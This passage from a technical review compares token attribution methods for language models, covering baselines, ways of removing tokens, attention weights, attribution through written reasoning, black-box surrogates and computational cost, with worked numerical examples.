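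According to Sarpong and Commey, changing the baseline from zeros to an average input can reverse the sign of most scores. They consider this a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unnamed or present the result as the only correct one.

The **path** is the route from the reference to the text. Integrated Gradients moves all embeddings along a straight line, through mixtures that correspond to no word. Another path switches the tokens on one at a time. For $f = x_1 x_2$, switching on $x_1$ first gives it a score of 0, because the output doesn't change until $x_2$ is also on, and $x_2$ then gets a score of 1. Every path gives the same total, but how it is split among the tokens depends on the path. Averaging the scores over all possible orders gives the Shapley values for that reference.

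The gradient norm and gradient × input use only the slope at the end of the path. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to know what would happen if the word were removed. The gradient can be used to estimate that only if the model is close to linear over the whole path, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

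The **perturbation distribution** determines which altered versions of the text a method uses and how much weight each one gets. It matters most for LIME, whose scores describe how the model responds to small edits if most of the altered texts lack one or two words, but how it handles fragments if most lack half their words.

The **conservation rule** determines how LRP and its relatives divide relevance among the inputs of a neuron. Take a small network with $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and output $h_1 - h_2$. The output always equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on it. With both inputs equal to 1, the basic LRP rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Another common rule amplifies positive contributions. If it doubles them, $h_1$ receives 4/3 and $h_2$ receives −1/3, which gives $x_1$ a score of 2/3 and $x_2$ a score of 1/3. Both sets of scores add up to the output, but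 the second credits $x_2$. Sarpong and Commey warn that some LRP rules can credit inputs that have no effect on the output.

### Why "good" can count for or against "not good"

Scores can differ even when two methods agree on what a missing word is. Suppose a sentiment model produces these logits for "positive" (the numbers are invented):

| Text | Logit |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not | −0.5 |
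| not good | −2 |

Leave-one-out starts from the full text and removes one word. Without "good", the logit rises from −2 to −0.5, so "good" gets a score of −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5. Without "not", the logit rises to +2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4.

Shapley values average over the two orders in which one can add the words:

$$S_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[2 - 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-2 - (-0.5)] = +0.25$$

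$$S_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-0.5 - 0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-2 - 2] = -2.25$$

Leave-one-out and Shapley values give "good" opposite signs because its effect depends on "not". By itself, "good" raises the logit by 2, but after "not" it lowers the logit by 1.5. Leave-one-out uses only the effect after "not", since "not" is in the text. The Shapley value is the average of the two effects, which is 0.25.

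Both calculations are correct, but their scores predict the effects of different edits. Removing "good" raises the logit by 1.5, as leave-one-out predicts, whereas the Shapley value suggests a fall of 0.25. Removing both words raises the logit by 2, exactly as the Shapley values predict, while the leave-one-out scores add up to a rise of 5.5.

LIME can give "good" a positive or a negative score, depending on how it weights the texts. With equal weights for all four texts and no penalty term, it gives the same scores as the Shapley values. If texts closer to the original get more weight, with 1 for the full text, ½ for each single word and ¼ for the empty text, the scores become −0.33 for "good" and −2.83 for "not", so "good" is negative again.

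A negative score for "good" is therefore poor evidence that the model treats the word itself as negative. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only to the extent that the methods make the same choices.

### What counts as a missing word?

The Shapley values and the LIME scores depend on the logits for an empty text and for the single word "not", and the training data for a model trained on film reviews may contain neither. Leave-one-out doesn't use the empty text, but its score for "good" still depends on the logit for "not". No word is neutral enough to represent a missing word. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "is" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so any change in the output may be due to the bad grammar. When tokens are parts of words, deleting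 one can also produce a different word, as when removing "un" from "unpredictable" leaves "predictable".

There are five common ways of removing a token:

- **Deletion** closes the gap, so that all later tokens move forward by one position.
- **A mask token** keeps the gap and the length of the text. BERT learned to guess masked words in its original training, but GPT-2 has no mask token.
- **A zero embedding** also keeps the position, but gives the model a vector that belongs to no token.
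- **Blocking attention** leaves the token in the text and prevents the model from using its position when it processes the others.
- **Sampling** replaces the token with words that a language model considers likely there, and averages the outputs.

Sampling replacements produces the most natural texts, but it gives highly predictable words low scores. In "I look forward to seeing you", almost no word except "to" fits between "forward" and "seeing", so sampling nearly always reproduces the original text and "to" scores close to zero. That score is a sensible measure of how much information the word adds, but a misleading measure of whether the model relies on it.

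Most of these operations can produce out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this is a problem even though the altered text does change the model's output. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output for such an input depends heavily on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

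They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which was never in the dictionary, so every score compares a word's output with one the model never learned. If one training run gives the mask token a logit of +0.5 and another gives it −0.5, a word with a logit of +0.2 in both runs would score −0.3 in the first and +0.7 in the second.

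Hase and colleagues also tested the five ways of removing a token. They trained BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) on a sentiment task (SST-2) and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), with ten training runs for each combination. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy, assuming that a larger drop means a stranger input. They removed the same tokens each way, so any difference in accuracy had to come from how the tokens were removed.

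Mask tokens and blocked attention worked best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the next-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. For BERT on the sentiment task, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Sampling was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

The result for sampling is harder to interpret than the others. If a language model rewrites most of a review, the new text may read normally but express a different opinion, which lowers accuracy even though the input isn't strange. Comparing mask tokens with zero embeddings avoids this problem because neither adds a misleading word.

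Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts. They added a second copy of each training example, with the same label but only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between methods of removing tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

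In the usual removal test of faithfulness, the extra training also reduced the average fall in the model's confidence by up to 24 points for explanations found by random search. Part of the search's earlier success had apparently come from finding odd inputs that made the model's confidence collapse. However, extra training produces a new model, so it cannot help anyone who needs to explain a model already in use.

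In 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the developer Guide Labs extended the concern to current language models. They write that autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token, have no trained baseline because they never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as missing information. Integrated Gradients with either baseline would then measure a change from an arbitrary starting point.

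Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned to reconstruct texts in which a mask token replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all. The mask therefore has a learned meaning of "no information at this position", and the team uses it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

The developers' argument about zeros and padding is convincing but limited. It rests on reasoning rather than an experiment measuring how much the scores worsen, and it doesn't rule out deletion, which gives an autoregressive model an ordinary, if sometimes ungrammatical, sequence of tokens. The team's claim that Steerling-8B was trained on the states along the path from mask to word seems too strong. Training replaced whole tokens with masks, whereas Integrated Gradients passes through embeddings that are, for example, 40 percent word and 60 percent mask. Training therefore covered both ends of the path, but not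 necessarily the points between them.

### What attention-based scores assume

Attention weights require neither a reference nor an altered text, so they avoid the problem of missing words. Using them as scores assumes that a position's weight shows how much its token mattered to the output. This can fail even within one layer, because the layer multiplies each weight by a vector before adding the results. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds less to the weighted sum than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposed fixes, including one by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) that accounts for the vectors' lengths.

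The best-known criticism of attention as an explanation rests on an experiment by Jain and Wallace (2019), who altered attention weights and left predictions practically unchanged. Their comparison of attention with other methods is harder to dismiss. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) reports that attention scores correlated only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, while those two correlated well with each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter find this comparison convincing and object to the altered weights.

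Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that the model computes attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its other parameters, and Jain and Wallace cut that connection when they inserted weights of their own. Jain and Wallace also chose new weights separately for each text. The film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier combines each review's tokens into a single number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights produce the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one.

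They also tested whether learned attention weights contain useful information, using LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. First they forced the model to attend equally to every token. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so they concluded that those datasets could not be used to answer the question. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.960 instead of 0.964. When the task was to detect diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

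Another test used the attention weights in a simpler network that processed each token without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently from the LSTM. The results for film reviews followed a similar pattern, but in a task on types of anaemia, the weights from the differently trained model did as well as the LSTM's (0.932 and 0.931).

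These tests make it hard to argue that learned attention is arbitrary, but they don't show that the token with the highest weight mattered most to a particular prediction. Weights can help another network on average and still misrepresent the importance of individual tokens.

Bastings and Filippova question the use of attention to find which input tokens mattered to a prediction, which is the goal of most papers in the debate. The intended reader of these papers is usually a developer who needs faithful scores. Gradients, LRP and leave-one-out are designed for this goal and cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point within it. Researchers even judge attention by comparing it with gradient-based scores, which they could use directly instead. Attention saves a backward pass, but Bastings and Filippova consider the saving too small to matter.

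Bastings and Filippova's argument doesn't depend on who is right about the altered weights, so it is the most useful one for someone choosing a method. It applies only to this goal and this reader. They consider the role of attention inside a model a good research topic, and they acknowledge that other methods also have problems, including out-of-distribution inputs.

One possible defence of attention is that the debate concentrated on classifiers, which often manage without it, whereas translation models get much worse if they have to attend equally to every word. Bastings and Filippova reply with a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues, in which gradient-type scores matched words to their translations better than attention did. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports Serrano and Smith's finding that attention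 weights combined with their gradients predicted a word's importance better than the weights alone.

Later work gives little reason to trust raw attention more. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Average attention was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the model would obey. However, these averages cover many attention units and could hide a few that behaved differently.

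Researchers still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and uses its attention scores to explain the prediction. The researchers checked these explanations by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how the predictions changed. This check was sensible, although removing each sentence in turn would have given them importance scores without using attention.

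## What does each method assume about the task?

Researchers developed most token attribution methods for classification, where a model reads one text and picks a label from a short, fixed list. Classification suits these methods because the model makes one decision, and the score of the chosen label is an obvious number to explain. Madsen and colleagues note that some other methods work only for tasks that turn one text into another.

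In span extraction, the model answers a question by marking a passage in a text. For example, the question might be "Where was Marie Curie born?" and the text "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". A BERT-type model gives every position one logit for starting the answer and another for ending it. Adding the two logits gives a single number, but the labels are positions in the text, so deleting "Marie" moves every later position by one, and deleting "Warsaw" removes the answer from the options. Masking avoids the shift, but if "Warsaw" is masked, the model would have to choose a mask token as its answer.

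A translation has many output tokens, and each depends on the words that the model has already written. Sarti and colleagues add that text generation often uses more complicated rules than picking the highest-scoring token. If a program samples a word that had a probability of 0.1, an attribution can explain why the word had that probability, but not why it was selected, because the selection was random.

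Open-ended generation adds a further difficulty because many answers can be acceptable. Removing a word from the prompt may make "Yes, that's right" less likely only because the model would now write "Correct". The drop still counts in the score, even though the meaning is the same.

### From a list of scores to a matrix

Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, treats every output token as a separate classification. For a translation of "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch, it works as follows:

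1. Fix the output. Either the model writes it, or the user supplies a text and the program reads off the probability that the model gives each token of it (forced decoding).
2. Choose the number to explain at each step, such as the probability of the token.
3. Score the English tokens for the first Dutch token.
4. Add that Dutch token to the inputs, score all of them for the next one, and repeat until the end.
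5. Put the lists of scores together in one table.

The result is a matrix in which $A_{ij}$ is the importance of input $i$ for output $j$. A translation model called M2M-100 wrote "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which wrongly turns "her job" into "his job". Each row holds the scores for one Dutch word:

| Output | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
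| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | | | |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | | | |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | | |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

A translation with five English words and five Dutch words gives 35 attribution scores, because each output word is scored against every input word and every earlier output word. A 500-token prompt with a 300-token answer gives almost 195,000 scores, and most methods need new passes through the model for every output token.

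In the row for "zijn" (his), "teacher" gets only 0.03, while "verliest" gets 0.18 and "leraar", which means a male teacher, gets 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suspect that the model has a strong prior preference for masculine words. But the highest score in the row, 0.21, is for "her", the word that the model mistranslated. Sarti and colleagues used a version of gradient × input that takes a norm instead of a dot product, so the scores have no sign and don't show whether "her" made "zijn" more or less likely.

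They then compared this translation with one that used the gender-neutral "leerkracht" for the teacher and the correct pronoun "haar". The noun's score for the pronoun rose by 0.18. Forced decoding allows such comparisons, but Sarti and colleagues warn that it is limited when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write itself.

For translation models, users can also exclude the output written so far from the inputs. This helps when they only want to match words to their translations, but it hides how earlier output affects what the model writes next. For example, a model may end its answer because it has already written "yes".

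### The choice of number to explain

Different numbers answer different questions. The logit or probability of a token concerns why the model favoured that token. Inseq also offers the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and removing one prompt token swaps the two probabilities. If the number to explain is the probability of "Canberra", leave-one-out gives the token a score of 0.8. If it is the entropy, the score is zero, because the swap doesn't change the entropy. Users can also explain the difference between two outputs.

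For a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the usual choice is the log-probability, which is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. This again gives one number, so the methods for classification apply, but the logarithm puts a lot of weight on unlikely tokens. If removing a prompt word lowers one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the sum falls by 1.1. If it lowers another's from 0.01 to 0.001, the sum falls by 2.3, although most readers would care more about the first change. Longer answers also tend to produce larger changes because their sums have more terms. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens.

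*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also scores prompt tokens by their importance to the whole response. It removes a token by leaving its value unspecified, so any token in the vocabulary could fill that position and the prompt keeps its length.

### Merging scores can change the ranking

Methods often score smaller units than the reader wants. Sarti and colleagues give the example of the word "Explanation", which a model may receive as the tokens "Expl" and "anation". Merging token scores into word scores, and perhaps word scores into sentence scores, requires a rule at each step.

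Suppose a model reads "unpredictable" as "un", "predict" and "able", with scores of −0.20, 0.25 and 0.20, while "best" and "comedy" are single tokens. Three common rules give three different rankings:

| Rule | best | unpredictable | comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Summing token scores is the natural choice for Integrated Gradients because it preserves the total, but it tends to favour long sentences. Averaging penalises words split into several tokens, and taking absolute values treats tokens that count against the output like tokens that support it. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses two numbers for each segment of a model's reasoning, one for the strength of its token scores and one for the consistency of their direction. It does this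 because tokens with negative scores may belong to a wrong attempt that still helped the model find the solution.

Merging token scores into a sentence score cannot recover an effect that the token scores missed. In the review "A great, great film. I saw it on Tuesday.", either "great" may be enough to make the output positive. Leave-one-out then gives each "great" a score near zero, so the first sentence's total is also near zero. Removing the sentence as a unit shows how much it matters, so this is usually the better approach for questions about sentences.

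### When the model writes down its reasoning

Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10. The answer is 10." To explain the final "10", leave-one-out removes the "3" from the prompt and uses forced decoding to keep the model's text unchanged. The model's input still contains "12 − 2 = 10" just before the answer, so the "10" remains almost certain and the "3" scores close to zero. If the model generated its reasoning again without the "3", the answer would probably change.

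Gradients don't solve the problem, because they capture only some indirect influences. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* uses Integrated Gradients on the grounds that it captures indirect as well as direct influences. It does capture influence through internal states, since the "3" can affect how the model represents the "12". But the "3" also caused the model to write "12" instead of, say, "8", and Integrated Gradients misses this influence because it treats the text as fixed.

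One option is to ask a narrower question. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines "thought attribution", which treats both the prompt and the model's written thoughts as inputs to the final response. Under this definition, "because of the line 12 − 2 = 10" would be a correct answer, even though it doesn't explain where the 12 came from.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the text instead. They take the full matrix, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that the inputs to each generated token have shares that add up to 1. Say that "12" gets a share of 0.9 from the "3" and 0.1 from the "2" in the prompt. The final "10" gets 0.05 from the "3", 0.35 from the "2" and 0.60 from the "12". The total share of the "3" is then

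$$0.05 + 0.60 \times 0.9 = 0.59,$$

and the "2" gets the remaining 0.41. For longer texts, with all direct shares in a matrix $A$, the same calculation over every path is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant sentences, using four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured coverage, the fraction of important sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. When they scored sentences by replacing them one at a time, tracing raised coverage for the smallest Llama model from 0.24 to 0.42. Across five scoring methods and four models, tracing improved coverage in 17 of 20 cases. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on these questions in removal tests of faithfulness, by an average of 16 percent.

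The removal tests are the stronger evidence, because any method can raise its coverage by spreading its scores evenly over the important sentences. Tracing also depends on its starting scores. With Integrated Gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 0.16 without tracing and 0.15 with it. Because the calculation discards negative scores, it cannot show that a prompt word made the answer less likely. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) builds a similar matrix for models that read images as well as text, and also counts contributions that pass through the generated reasoning.

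The same problem occurs in conversations, where a model may rely on its own earlier summary of something the user said. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this problem provenance collapse. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. That answer depends on a health reason the customer gave several turns earlier, but ordinary attribution gives the highest score to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention whether the insurance applies.

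Step-by-step tracing finds the turns that matter most to a statement, does the same for each of those turns, and continues until it reaches something that came from outside the model. In a test on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, it found 82 to 94 percent of the original sources, while single-pass attribution found 11 to 38 percent. Single-pass attribution gave any score to fewer than 20 percent of the true sources two steps back from the statement.

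Some of the gap comes from the test set-up. In the main experiments, small open models read conversations that other models had written. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead analysed text it had generated, single-pass attention found 70 percent of the sources on one dataset, up from 35 percent, though on a smaller set of statements. Tracing still found more, at 98 percent.

High recall also doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful to the model. When Tang and colleagues ran their tracing with a simple text-similarity score that uses no information from inside the model, recall on the harder dataset rose from 40 to 77 percent. Language models produced the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure agreement with those answers, not the model's internal causes. The tracing is still useful for finding where a wrong claim entered a conversation.

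Wei and colleagues examine how much a model depends on the prompt over the course of its reasoning. They remove each unit of the prompt and the reasoning in turn, such as a sentence, and measure the change in the log-probability of every later unit. They then use a linear model to turn these changes into two matrices, one for the influence of the prompt and one for the influence of earlier output. Across four reasoning models, the prompt's relative influence was high at the start, fell, and then rose again, usually peaking 50 to 80 percent of the way through.

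Wei and colleagues suggest, but have not yet confirmed, that the models were checking their answers against the question. If so, a prompt word's direct score on a late step may not be close to zero. The score may still understate the word's influence on the answer, because the late check is only part of that influence.

They also compared their method with two others by removing each method's highest-ranked units and measuring how far the log-probability fell. On school-level maths problems with one 8-billion-parameter model, their method scored 231, the better version of an earlier masking method scored 196, and asking a language model to rank the steps scored at most 136. The test favours their method because both rely on changes in log-probability, but it is hard to explain the poor result for asking a model by that alone.

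The masking method comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which also uses resampling, where the model writes new continuations from a given point. Forced decoding explains one particular text. Resampling lets the reasoning change, so it captures influence that forced decoding misses and explains what the model tends to do, though Wei and colleagues note that it takes far more compute. Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences, typically ones that make a plan or go back on an earlier step, had an outsized effect on what followed.

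### Models that return only text

If a closed model returns only text, a user can estimate the probability of a label by running the same prompt many times and counting how often the model answers with that label. This doesn't work for long answers, because the model will hardly ever produce the same one twice.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a much smaller model to stand in for the closed model. They collect prompts and the closed model's responses, and turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The small model learns to give each pair of prompt and response an "energy", a number that is low if the two fit together. They train it on both real pairs and mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt with part of the response to another.

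A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence. It gives each prompt sentence a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$E(\text{selected}, \text{target}) - E(\text{rest}, \text{target}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The selected sentences should fit the target and the rest should not. The last term keeps the selection small. Collecting the training data takes 20,000 queries, and new explanations then need none. LIME needs about 1,000 queries for each prompt, so it uses more queries in total after about 20 prompts.

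To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran the model once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how much better the first text preserved the target sentence. They measured this by whether the new text implied the sentence, by similarity of meaning, and by log-likelihood. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the differences were:

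| Method | Implies the sentence | Similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, using only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching similar strings | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own judgment | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The surrogate is clearly better than chance, but LIME beats it on all three measures, and simple string matching, which doesn't use the model at all, beats it on two. Rezaee and colleagues treat the first measure as the most reliable, and by that measure methods with more access to Llama did only slightly better. LIME with access to probabilities scored 0.149, and leave-one-out with whole sentences 0.123. They also write that the surrogate does better than the models' explanations of their own outputs. This holds for Llama, but on the first measure Gemma-2-9B-It's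 explanations of its own outputs scored 0.289, against 0.228 for the surrogate.

These faithfulness tests used open models that the researchers treated as closed. For GPT-4o mini, which is closed, the main results concern plausibility, meaning whether the surrogate chose the same sentences as other language models. It often did, but there were exceptions. In one case, a user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five." For a sentence in the answer, which used a box of cookies as its example, the surrogate gave the request for a simple explanation a score of 0.82 and the question 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 0.20 and 0.80. Either could be right, and finding out would require removing the request and running the model again.

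The surrogate mostly learns which sentences tend to go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational, not causal. LIME's extra queries seem worthwhile for a few important prompts, but the surrogate makes more sense for checking thousands of similar ones.

### Which methods suit which tasks

In the table, "direct" means a method works without changes, and "adapt" means the user must first make the change listed in the bottom row. The ratings show whether a method can produce scores for the task. The doubts about whether attention weights explain predictions apply throughout.

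| Method | One label | Answer span | Translation | Long answer | Long answer, text-only access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | direct | adapt | adapt | adapt | unsuitable |
| Integrated Gradients | direct | adapt | adapt | adapt | unsuitable |
| LRP | direct | adapt | adapt | adapt | unsuitable |
| Attention weights | direct | adapt | direct | adapt | unsuitable |
| Leave-one-out | direct | adapt | adapt | adapt | adapt |
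| LIME, KernelSHAP | direct | adapt | adapt | adapt | adapt |
| Exact Shapley values | direct for short texts | unsuitable | adapt for short texts | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Energy-based surrogate | unsuitable | unsuitable | unsuitable | direct, sentences only | direct, sentences only |
| *Change needed* | – | combine start and end; mask tokens instead of deleting them | score each output token separately | score whole sentences; trace influence through any written reasoning | generate new answers and compare their meaning |

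## How much computation does each method need?

Running the model takes nearly all the computation in token attribution, so one can compare methods by counting their forward and backward passes. Lyu and colleagues rank methods that alter the input as needing more computation than gradient methods. This ranking is correct when the user wants to explain a single output number for a long text, but it can reverse when the user wants scores for every token of an answer. Gradient methods then need a backward pass for each output token, while methods that alter the input can score all the output tokens from the same runs.

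### What one pass costs

A forward pass does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is about 16 trillion operations.

A backward pass goes through the same weight matrices in reverse order. If a layer computes $y = Wx$ and $g$ is the gradient with respect to $y$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top g$, which takes as many operations as the forward step. Software for training models also computes the gradient with respect to the weights, $g x^\top$, which takes the same number of operations again. Attribution doesn't need this second product, but a program will still compute it unless it is switched off. A backward pass therefore takes as much arithmetic as one or two forward passes, and the comparisons below assume two.

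The gap can be wider in practice. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* reports timings for Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 data-centre GPU that imply a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass.

### Counting the passes

The table shows how many passes each method needs to explain one number for a text of $n$ tokens, next to the amount of computation that Sarpong and Commey list in their survey. They write $d$ for the number of tokens, "net" for a forward pass plus a backward pass, and "fwd" for a forward pass alone.

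| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Sarpong and Commey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | 1 | 1 | net |
| LRP | 1 | 1 | net |
| Integrated Gradients, $K$ steps | $K$ | $K$ | $K$ · net |
| GradientSHAP, $M$ samples | $M$ | $M$ | $K$ · $M$ · net |
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 0 | – |
| LIME, $M$ masks | $M$ | 0 | $M$ · fwd |
| KernelSHAP, $M$ masks | $M$ | 0 | $M$ · $d$ · fwd |
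| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | 0 | $2^d$ · fwd |

Attention weights need almost no extra computation, although some fast implementations of attention never store the full table of weights, so a program has to recompute the ones it needs. Leave-one-out needs one model run for the original text and one for each removed token. Exact Shapley values need one run for every subset of tokens. Integrated Gradients needs a gradient at each of its $K$ steps, where $K$ is typically 20 to 300 according to Sarpong and Commey.

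They also write that the amount of computation spans seven orders of magnitude, from one backward pass to exact Shapley values. That range is right for an input of about 23 tokens, since $2^{23}$ is 8.4 million. For the eight-token comedy review, exact Shapley values need 256 forward passes, which is practical. For 1,000 tokens they need $2^{1000}$ passes, a number with 302 digits.

The table has two disagreements. The one over GradientSHAP is harmless because the number of passes depends on the implementation. The method's formula averages over random baselines and random points on the path, so a program can draw one point for each of $M$ baselines and finish in $M$ passes. Sarpong and Commey's count fits a program that takes $K$ steps from each baseline.

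The extra factor $d$ for KernelSHAP looks like an error. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, runs the model only once per mask before fitting its regression, and the formula in Sarpong and Commey's own survey also has one model output per mask. With 1,000 tokens and 2,000 masks, the extra factor would mean 2 million model runs instead of 2,000.

The number of tokens affects the computation KernelSHAP needs in other ways. Solving the regression takes about $M n^2$ operations, or 2 billion in this example, but a single forward pass of the 8-billion-parameter model takes thousands of times more. The regression also needs at least as many masks as it has unknown coefficients, so $M$ has to grow with the length of the text. KernelSHAP needs at least $n + 1$ runs, the same number as leave-one-out, and stable scores require more.

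The number of runs does multiply if the user replaces each missing token with several alternatives and averages the outputs. With ten alternatives, each mask takes ten runs. A factor of $d$ would be correct for another way of estimating Shapley values, which adds the tokens one at a time in random orders and needs about $d$ runs for each order. Sarpong and Commey also describe that method, and may have applied its factor of $d$ to KernelSHAP.

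### Memory

During a forward pass, a program can discard most of a layer's internal states as soon as the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs these states to compute the gradients, so the program has to keep them for all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each produces up to about 80,000 intermediate numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 5 megabytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens, on top of 16 gigabytes for the model itself.

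A program can instead store only the input to each layer and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the stored states to about 0.3 megabytes per token, but the recomputation requires about one additional forward pass.

Attention weights need little computation but can take even more memory, because each attention unit has a weight for every pair of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 such units in each layer, or 1,024 in total. Storing all their weights takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens and 33 gigabytes for 4,000. Methods that use only the weights at the last position don't need to store the rest.

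Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP need no more memory than ordinary use of the model, as long as they process one altered text at a time.

### A 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer

Suppose a user gives a model a 1,000-token prompt, gets a 100-token answer, and wants to know how much each prompt token contributed to each answer token.

With **gradient × input**, one forward pass over the prompt and the answer gives the logits of all 100 answer tokens, because each token's logit depends only on the tokens before it. Each logit's gradient then needs its own backward pass, for a total of 100. A program that processes the answer one token at a time, as Sarti and colleagues' library Inseq does, also repeats the forward pass for each token.

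**Integrated Gradients** with 50 steps takes 50 forward-backward passes per answer token, or 5,000 for a 100-token answer. The answer tokens could share the same 50 forward passes, but 5,000 backward passes would remain.

**Leave-one-out** removes one prompt token at a time, keeps the answer fixed by forced decoding, and computes the new probabilities of all the answer tokens in a single forward pass. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, it needs 1,000 passes beyond the original one to produce all 100,000 scores. **LIME** and **KernelSHAP** can also use each masked run for every answer token, with a separate regression for each token.

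The next table converts these counts into forward passes, counting a backward pass as two. It also covers explaining the log-probability of the whole answer as one number, and a 100-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer. The text has 1,100 tokens in either case, so each pass takes about the same amount of computation.

| Method | 1,000 → 100, each answer token | 1,000 → 100, whole answer | 100 → 1,000, each answer token | 100 → 1,000, whole answer |
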